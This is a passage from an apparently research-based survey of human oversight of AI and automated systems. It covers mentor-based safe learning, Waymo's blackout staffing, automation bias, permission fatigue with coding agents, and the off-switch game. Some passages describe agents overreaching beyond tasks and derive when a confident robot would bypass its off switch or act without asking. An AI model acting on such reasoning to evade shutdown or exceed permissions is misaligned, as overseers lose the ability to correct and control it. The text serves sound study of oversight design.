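Whether a class is learnable depends partly on who chooses the situations. The threshold rule is easy to learn if pressures vary naturally. But an opponent who controls the pressure exactly can keep choosing values between those the agent already knows, forcing any number of wrong predictions. Against such an opponent, the general proof requires a stricter condition that threshold rules do not meet. Plaut and colleagues show that some classes that fail this condition are still manageable, because mistakes close to a known answer carry little risk,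 but they leave the general question open. Designers should not assume a guarantee for naturally varying inputs will hold against an adversary.

### Irreversible environments

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still do its job badly. The 2024 model also does not require the agent's actions to affect what it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where each action affects the next state, some changes are permanent and the agent can never start over. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap on its first move keeps getting further behind the mentor for the rest of the comparison.

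The two results are linked because an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe must stay close to the mentor's course. If it leaves that course, it can lose at most the reward from all *T* steps, so its regret is at most about *T* times its excess risk in the earlier model. That excess risk approaches zero as *T* grows, so the regret per step does too.

Unlike Kosoy's proof, the 2025 paper's proof allows infinitely many states and needs no list of possible worlds, but its guarantee is weaker. The agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor, while Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible policy even when its adviser often chooses poorly among safe actions.

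It may also ask a great many questions. The bound on queries grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation, such as temperature or pressure. Ignoring constants, which also grow with *n*, this gives:

| Features | Share of a million steps on which the agent asks | Steps needed before it asks on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
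| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image has far more than ten features, although a good summary of it might not. Having many features is a problem because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of queries.

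They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Some of its calculations require a lot of computation, and it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. In practice, the measure could miss a mislabelled valve, like the detectors of unfamiliar inputs discussed earlier, and the robot would then not ask the adviser.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

Sometimes no adviser is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only abstain or commit to a policy it already has. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward can change only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

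They prove two limits on what such an agent can do. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. But caution cannot help an agent that meets only very unfamiliar situations, because it has no safe way to discover whether its policy works there. It may cause a disaster by committing or lose a large benefit by abstaining.

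The algorithm avoids both extremes by setting a trusted region around the familiar situation and always abstaining outside it. It divides this region into small cells and tracks the average reward in each. The agent commits in a cell until even a generous estimate of the reward there is negative, and from then on it abstains in that cell. It therefore makes some harmful choices to learn, but the size of the trusted region limits the harm from each.

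The radius of the region is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, or about 14 for a million steps and 21 for a billion. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero, but slowly when there are many features or when very unfamiliar situations are common. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their agent can always make up for a mistake if it runs long enough, which would be impossible in a real trap.

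The method also requires abstention to be harmless. That is reasonable for a system that can decline to recommend a treatment while a doctor continues the usual care. But doing nothing was harmful in the fast leak, so designers can use this method only where they have already found a safe fallback state.

### Advisers who err, tire and disagree

All the guarantees involving an adviser depend on assumptions that real people will break. A sane adviser never enters a trap, but suppose a human adviser does so in one delegation out of 1,000. Over 1,000 delegations, the chance of entering at least one trap is 63%. The agent's caution does not reduce this risk, because the adviser, not the agent, is acting.

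*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for an imperfect adviser, but only one whose errors cause smaller losses as the horizon grows. This is a difficult requirement for human advisers, who do not become more reliable because a project lasts longer. A reader's comment on the essay explains that the agent delegates up to *H*^⅔ times, so the average loss per delegation has to shrink faster than that number grows. Over a million rounds, the agent could delegate 10,000 times, and each delegation would have to lose, on average, well under a ten-thousandth of the total value.

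If a mentor is unsafe, an agent that matches the mentor is unsafe too. A mentor with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding it for 100,000 steps. An agent with the same odds would still satisfy the theorem. Plaut and colleagues argue that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

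An adviser's mistake can also do lasting damage even when it causes no immediate harm. Suppose a tired adviser sends the plant robot into a room without testing for gas, and the room happens to be safe that day. Kosoy's agent will discard every hypothesis under which its adviser never sends the robot into an untested room. If no remaining hypothesis rules the action out, the robot can from then on enter that room without a gas test whenever its plan calls for it.

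Allowing for the adviser's mistakes by including a small chance of a slip in every hypothesis would stop the agent from ever delegating, because the adviser might then take any action under any hypothesis, and every action would pass the check. Designers could instead let the agent act alone only if the probability that the adviser would take the action meets a minimum, such as 1%. That seems sensible, but Kosoy's proof covers only the test of whether the adviser might take the action at all.

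Tiredness also breaks the assumption, made in both lines of research, that the adviser or mentor follows a fixed policy. A person may choose differently in the eighth hour of a shift than in the first, and users of the robot built by Fong and colleagues grew tired of its questions. An agent could treat tiredness as part of the situation, but it would have to know how tired the adviser was and consider more hypotheses. Tripling the number of hypotheses would make Kosoy's regret bound more than five times as large.

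Different advisers may also give different answers. If several people share the work and the agent treats them as one adviser, it can accept as safe anything that any of them does, including the least careful. In the approach of Plaut and colleagues, the limit on mistakes no longer applies when answers contradict each other, because no single policy fits them all. An agent that knows who answered could keep a separate record for each adviser, but would need more answers in total.

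Even careful, consistent advisers can be wrong about the facts. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when the adviser is unsure about the world, the agent can at best approach what would be optimal given the adviser's beliefs, and only if those beliefs are well calibrated. If the adviser does not know that someone switched two valve labels, the robot will learn to trust the labels too. Advisers may also misjudge a situation because they cannot see the agent's plan.

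A practical safeguard is to require several demonstrations before the agent may take a risky action alone. Suppose an adviser wrongly takes a shortcut in 1% of delegations. Over ten delegations, the agent has almost a 10% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once, but only about a 0.01% chance of seeing it three times. This assumes the mistakes are independent, so the demonstrations should come from different people on different shifts.

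## Staffing the people who advise and override

The guarantees for learning agents assume that an adviser answers as soon as the agent asks. In practice, an organisation has to employ enough people to answer, give them time to understand each question, and keep their judgement reliable through thousands of mostly harmless requests. Waymo's remote staff could not answer quickly enough during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

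### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can cross and waits for their answer, which leaves the decision to them.

In a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

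- **About noon.** Signals began to fail, but for some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- **About 3 pm.** Waymo started returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 pm.** Requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
- **About 5:55 pm.** Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park or recall the cars.

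Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve the car. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers, but it omits waits shorter than two minutes.

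The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, summarising a public hearing in March 2026, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had told the regulator its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Both descriptions can be true, but a count of incidents doesn't measure how serious they were.

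Emergency workers also struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its responses to both the hotline and the cars.

Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

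Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In an earlier post, *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said this kind of information would let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Both measures should help in the next blackout, but they may do little in a flood or an earthquake, when cars would send different kinds of requests. Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks when traffic is most disorderly, although Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

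Neither measure adds staff. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase capacity. It separately published a fleet-wide ratio of one person for every 43 cars. At that ratio, 829 cars would have about 19 people. Up to 70 would be available if no other city needed help.

### What a car does while it waits

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car's level of automation depends on what it does while it waits for remote staff. Engineers grade automated driving from 0 to 5. A level 3 car relies on a person to take over when it reaches its limits. A level 4 car needs no human to keep it safe, because it can reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. Smith would accept a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it simply pauses in a live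 traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

He has pressed for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Without one, a company could describe a stop in the middle of a junction as the car's safe fallback. Where the car stops affects how many staff the company needs. If a waiting car can pull over, a slow answer only delays its passenger, but if it blocks the road, the company needs enough staff to answer almost at once.

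Smith also suspects that companies manage their queues of requests badly. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When that happens, staff who answer requests in the order they arrived can waste answers on cars that are still blocked. They need to free the car at the front first, which requires software that treats the cars as a group.

### Why staffing must follow surges

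Suppose ten advisers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 20 a minute. The cars normally send 10 a minute. Then a blackout raises this to 40:

| Minutes into the surge | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The backlog lasts longer than the blackout. If requests return to 10 a minute after half an hour, the advisers can reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute, so clearing it takes another hour. Calling in ten more advisers after ten minutes would only stop the backlog from growing during the surge, because 20 advisers would answer 40 requests a minute while 40 more arrived.

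Average demand can hide an overload. A day with one hour at 40 requests a minute and 23 hours at 10 averages 11.25 a minute, which is 56% of the 20 the advisers can handle. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask for help at once. If the cars asked independently, only about one minute in 600 would bring more than 20 requests, and a minute with 40 would almost never occur. Managers should therefore plan for the largest surge a single cause could produce, even if it happens once a year.

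Few companies will pay twenty people to wait for that hour, so they also need a way to reduce demand quickly. If the longest acceptable wait for a car is two minutes, the queue in the example reaches that limit two minutes into the surge. Waymo took about 55 minutes to go from a surge to a suspension. An automatic rule could stop new trips once the queue passes a set length, before anyone has worked out the cause.

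Sorting requests by urgency helps too. If 2 of the 40 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an ambulance or another robotaxi, advisers can answer those immediately and use their remaining capacity for 18 others. One adviser could also confirm that the lights at a junction are dead and apply the answer to every car that arrives there. That saves a great deal of work, but one mistaken answer affects all of those cars. The designers need a standing order for the cars that still get no answer, just as they do for lost contact.

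### Time to take over

A person who receives a request still has to understand the situation. Most measurements of how long this takes come from driving simulators.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people travel at 70 miles per hour in a simulated automated car, which occasionally asked them to resume control. There was no emergency, so they could take as long as they liked. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 140 metres in the median time and 800 metres in the longest. A warning designed for the typical driver would leave the slowest ones far too little time.

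Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over in about 2.7 seconds on average, and faster in urgent situations. Regaining steady control can take longer. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed up to about 40 seconds after taking over before their steering settled.

The drivers in these experiments were sitting in the car, had seen the road a moment earlier and expected to be asked to take over. A remote operator may be looking at an unfamiliar street through a camera after an hour of other work. The total delay also includes time spent waiting in the queue and the communication delay. An organisation should measure it with its own staff, under realistic workloads, and plan for the slow responses. If even a good operator needs 20 seconds to understand a scene, a takeover cannot prevent a collision five seconds away, so the agent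 needs a fallback that works without an operator.

### Automation bias

More time will not help much if the operator just accepts the machine's answer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this by having students watch gauges in a simulated flying task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of students followed it.

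Professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a study by Mosier and colleagues (1998). Those who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and made fewer mistakes. This supports giving one person clear responsibility for an override, provided they have the time and information to carry it out.

How much people know about AI also seems to affect how far they rely on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries made identification decisions in a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. An introductory course could therefore make operators more prone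 to this bias if it gives them confidence in the system without showing them how it fails.

Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. It also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Training therefore has to include cases where the machine is right and the operator's instinct is wrong. The study was a survey experiment, so it cannot show how the same people would behave at an air-defence console with a minute to decide.

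### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

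The British inquiry found several contributing causes. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived. The crew had been trained mainly to recognise general types of threat, with little attention to false alarms. An operator who has rarely seen the system make a mistake has little reason to doubt it, and this crew could not easily ask anyone else.

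On 2 April, a battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and they fired because the system was in its automatic mode. Nobody made a separate decision to fire, unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, who made a bad one. Training against automation bias would not have been enough, because the officer also needed to know which mode the weapon was in.

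The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and recommended more operator oversight and control. By its count, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, in a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a very low misclassification rate was likely to lead Patriot to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

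### Approving a software agent's actions

An air-defence crew may have to decide only once in a war whether to let an automated system act, while someone supervising a coding agent can face dozens of these decisions in a day. This is because many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and approving them is right. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous one. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It also gave the same commands to an automated classifier:

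| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. An organisation that counts human approval as a second layer of protection should check how much protection it adds.

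The testers also did worse after many requests, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most approval requests with the classifier. The testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a useless classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

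People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so attention seems to follow risk to some extent. One interviewee described the pressure to check less, saying that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

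The obvious alternative, writing rules in advance, may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. For example, the agent read the user's bank records to help plan a trip budget. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules people wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. People had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent acted, and they then approved most of the overreach.

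Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives the user enough context to disagree, whereas a single command is hard to judge without knowing its purpose. Designers could have the agent ask fewer questions, each about a larger decision. They would still need to check that the agent follows the approved plan.

### Interrupting a software agent

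Approval rates don't measure how often users watch an agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so most corrections depended on the user noticing a problem.

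These developers were early adopters working on public projects, and they may be more demanding than most. They also objected mostly after the agent had finished a turn. That is usually soon enough to discard bad code, but it would be too late to stop a robot from venting a tank.

According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may have learned to save their attention for the moments that need it, or they may interrupt more because approving everything lets more mistakes through.

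*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers considered supervising an agent demanding even when their workload fell. It recommends that managers count supervision as work and leave time for it, and that agents confirm the goal before they start and show what each action will change. The paper also proposes a hypothesis worth testing: developers who watch and interrupt an agent review its approval requests less closely. If this is right, using both safeguards gives less protection than the sum of what each gives alone.

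### Loss of skill in overseers

People take longer to recover a lost skill than to recover from fatigue, which passes after a night's sleep. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves people with the rare and difficult cases while removing the everyday practice that would prepare them.

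Mitchell and colleagues add a second step that is specific to AI. Developers often train agents on signals such as user approval. If a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, the approval counts as evidence that the summary was good. Over time, training could favour summaries that discourage scrutiny, which would make the next overseer's job harder. The researchers present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have measured it.

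The evidence for the first step is better. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed, such as the patients. The doctors also used AI as an aid, which is not quite the same job as supervising an agent.

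An objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while they unfold. That is a fair distinction, though it does not show how much skill people lose or how fast. The practical response is to measure it, and several of their proposed remedies would do so:

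- Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- They regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- They take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs across shifts.
- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether overseers catch them.
- The person who approves the work is not someone who benefits from its approval.

Planted errors are particularly useful because they measure overseers' skill and also make errors less rare. If one real request in 10,000 is dangerous, an overseer who handles 200 a day sees one about every 50 working days. Planting one in every 100 requests adds two a day. Airports similarly insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The planted action must never be able to run. An overseer who misses several should get a rest or more training.

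All of these remedies take time, and some have side effects. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that managers may turn it into a performance score. Staff would then have a reason to reject too much to avoid missing a planted error. They also acknowledge early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

### Whether real-time override can be the main safeguard

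This evidence supports the more radical position that organisations should stop relying on last-minute overrides. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes this argument about weapons in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He calls real-time override "structurally fragile" because the operator has no more information than the system, has less capacity to process it, and is subject to stress and fatigue.

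Santoro gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. A soldier who sees a white van has to judge from its movements and surroundings whether it is dangerous. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect one stressed person to do better. Someone also has to decide how many missed threats to accept in exchange for fewer civilian deaths. He thinks commanders should decide this in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not depend on who is on duty.

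He would keep people in operations. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a pattern of engagements drifting from what commanders expected, and would not intervene in individual decisions.

The argument is strongest when the operator has only the machine's information and seconds to act, and weaker when the operator has a separate source. A Patriot crew with a working link to headquarters, for example, might have learned that friendly aircraft were returning along that route. Also, even if engineers could build a cue into a model "in principle," they may not have built it into the one in use.

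Relying only on judgement at the design stage is also a problem because designers cannot foresee every case. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build AI agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures beforehand. Thorough testing of long sequences is also too expensive for most organisations that use agents. Before the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo's designers had foreseen dark traffic lights and given the cars a reasonable rule for them, but had not prepared for so many cars requesting confirmation at once.

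Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, published by the US National Defense University, want to keep human judgement in the decision process. They consider passive monitoring insufficient and propose enforced reviews, auditable decision logs, and mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold. They accept that for the most autonomous systems, control moves to testing and doctrine before the mission. They therefore disagree with Santoro mainly about the cases in between, where there is some time to decide.

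Santoro's monitors would be prone to losing concentration, because they would be looking for drift in a system that nearly always works. They also could not prevent the first mistake, because a pattern takes more than one event to appear. They could not have saved the Tornado, although a monitor who treated its loss as a sign of wider trouble might have prevented the shootdown ten days later.

When decisions take seconds, the main safeguard has to be the design, including limits on where and when the agent may act. When there are minutes, a human decision is worthwhile if the person has information the agent lacks. An organisation can check whether the human step helps by comparing outcomes with and without it, as in the test with planted commands. If the step adds almost nothing, the organisation can put the effort elsewhere.

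### Arranging advice to an operator

When there is time for a human decision, an operator may consult several advisers, including an AI system. More advisers help only if they speak up when their own judgment differs from the others'. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the second and third repeat whatever the first one says, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the three matching answers give the operator false confidence.

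Each adviser should write down a first opinion before hearing anyone else's. The operator should do the same before looking at the agent's recommendation, so that they are less likely to anchor on it. One line is enough, such as "close valve B, because the label matches the drawing". Advisers should also say what they saw and what they inferred, because three people relying on the same label have contributed only one piece of evidence.

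Everyone must know who decides, and whose advice prevails when there is no time to discuss it. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, while the aircraft's collision avoidance system instructed them to climb. The crew followed the controller. The other aircraft's pilots also descended, as their own system had instructed. The guidance available to the Russian crew did not make clear which instruction took priority, and international rules later made it explicit that pilots should follow the system. Staffing also contributed, as the controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested.

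The named decider should be whoever has the authority, the current information and a working control, even if someone more senior is present. If the decider changes during an incident, the old and new deciders should both confirm the handover aloud, so there is never a moment when each thinks the other is in charge.

Advisers need a way to record their disagreement with a decision, and serious objections have to reach the person making it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the original recommendation or that the engineers still objected. A note recording who disagreed, why, and what evidence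 would change their mind could have gotten the objection past the managers to those officials.

In an emergency, the note recording advisers' opinions can wait until the action is over. Only one adviser should speak to the operator, and the rest can write. Afterwards, the organisation can compare the recorded opinions with what happened and learn which advisers tend to be right about which problems. The comparison should include decisions that turned out well, because a good outcome can hide bad advice. If advisers learn that managers read their dissent only when looking for someone to blame, they will stop recording it.

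## When an agent should defer to someone who knows less

Even an alert, well-trained and well-advised operator can know less about a situation than the agent waiting for their decision. The plant robot may have readings from a dozen sensors while the operator has one blurred camera picture. Deference means waiting for a human decision and accepting it, so an operator who knows less may stop an action that was right. Decision theorists have worked out when an agent that is trying to help would defer despite that risk.

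### The off-switch game

Most goals give an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve them once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an agent would leave its off switch working anyway. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off.

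Suppose the plant robot can drain a tank. Draining it is worth +10 if the tank holds waste that the operator wants gone, and −6 if it holds a solvent that the operator needs. The robot assigns equal probability to the two cases, and the operator knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the tank holds waste | If it holds solvent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain it at once | +10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
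| Wait for the operator | +10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is best because the operator lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. Let *U* be the value of the action to the human. A robot that decides alone can either act, which is worth E[*U*] on average, or do nothing, which is worth 0, so the best it can get is max(E[*U*], 0). A robot that waits for a human who always judges correctly gets *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages E[max(*U*, 0)]. This second value is never lower than the first, for the same reason that free information cannot hurt someone who uses it well.

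Waiting is better than acting by the amount of harm the human prevents, which here is half of 6, or 3. This gain falls to zero if the robot is certain that the action is good, but it is never negative if the human judges perfectly. Even a very confident robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

Waiting for the human helps only if the human's decision is linked to the value of the action. If a faulty power supply switched the robot off half the time, whatever was in the tank, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that treats the human as a random event like this never strictly prefers waiting. To have a reason to wait, it must treat a press of the switch as evidence that its estimate was wrong.

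### Operators who make mistakes

Real operators are less reliable than the one in the table. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, regardless of what is in the tank, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*. With 10% errors it is worth 4.2, more than double the value of acting alone. At 37.5%, waiting and acting alone are worth the same, and above that the robot does better by draining the tank itself.

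The limit on operator error falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot is 99% sure that the tank holds waste, acting is worth 9.84 and waiting for a perfect operator is worth 9.9. Waiting is then the worse choice if the operator errs more than 0.6% of the time. Few people are that accurate, so a confident robot that reasons this way will seldom wait.

People also make more mistakes when less is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the operator would wrongly block the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 23% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 3.7. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the gain from waiting is

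σ² E[π′] − |μ| *P*(*C*)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to the action's value, and *P*(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains most from waiting when it is very unsure and the human's decisions follow the value closely. It gains less when the expected gain or loss from the action is large, because a mistaken correction then loses more value.

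The paper's example of a case where the robot should not defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler could not recognise a driving fault or respond to it, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer, but past a certain point it reduced the value of what the robot achieved. The reduction was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. Since an overconfident robot is hard to correct, the aim is calibration, meaning confidence that matches the evidence. Current language models are not well calibrated on difficult tasks.

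### When neither side sees everything

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. Each side sees part of the situation, and both still want the same result.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files with an agent's help. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent does not. The agent has a piece of code that works properly on only one version. It knows whether the code is legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and the user does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

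| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide from the version number alone. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses it, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so the user allows it. This policy yields an average of 1 over all four cases.

The agent can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting for the user only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the code is modern, the user allows it on version 2.0, for +5, and refuses it on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. So even an agent that shares the goal of a perfectly rational user sometimes acts without asking.

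They also identify two situations in which one side can make every decision. If the agent's observations reveal nothing beyond what the human's observations already show, they are redundant, and always waiting is an optimal plan, even if the human is missing some of the facts. The original game is a special case of this. If the human's observations are the redundant ones, never waiting is an optimal plan.

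In that second case, the operator sees only the picture that the plant robot sends and has no other relevant knowledge. Under the model's assumptions, this operator's approval cannot improve on the robot's own decision. Two of those assumptions are that the robot interprets its observations correctly and that it values every outcome as the operator does, but an operator is often there because nobody is sure of either.

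### Why more information can reduce deference

It seems natural that an agent would wait more often for a better-informed human. Garber and colleagues found a counterexample in a version of the file game with three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the agent always to wait and for the user to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the user can see the full number, the best plan is for the agent to run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which the user refuses on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the agent waits half as often.

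With the extra digit, the pair can run the code in every case except the one that loses 5, which they could not single out before. To do this, the user has to know that the agent asks only about code B, so the agent must not ask about code A. If the agent waited every time, the user could not tell from its waiting which code it had.

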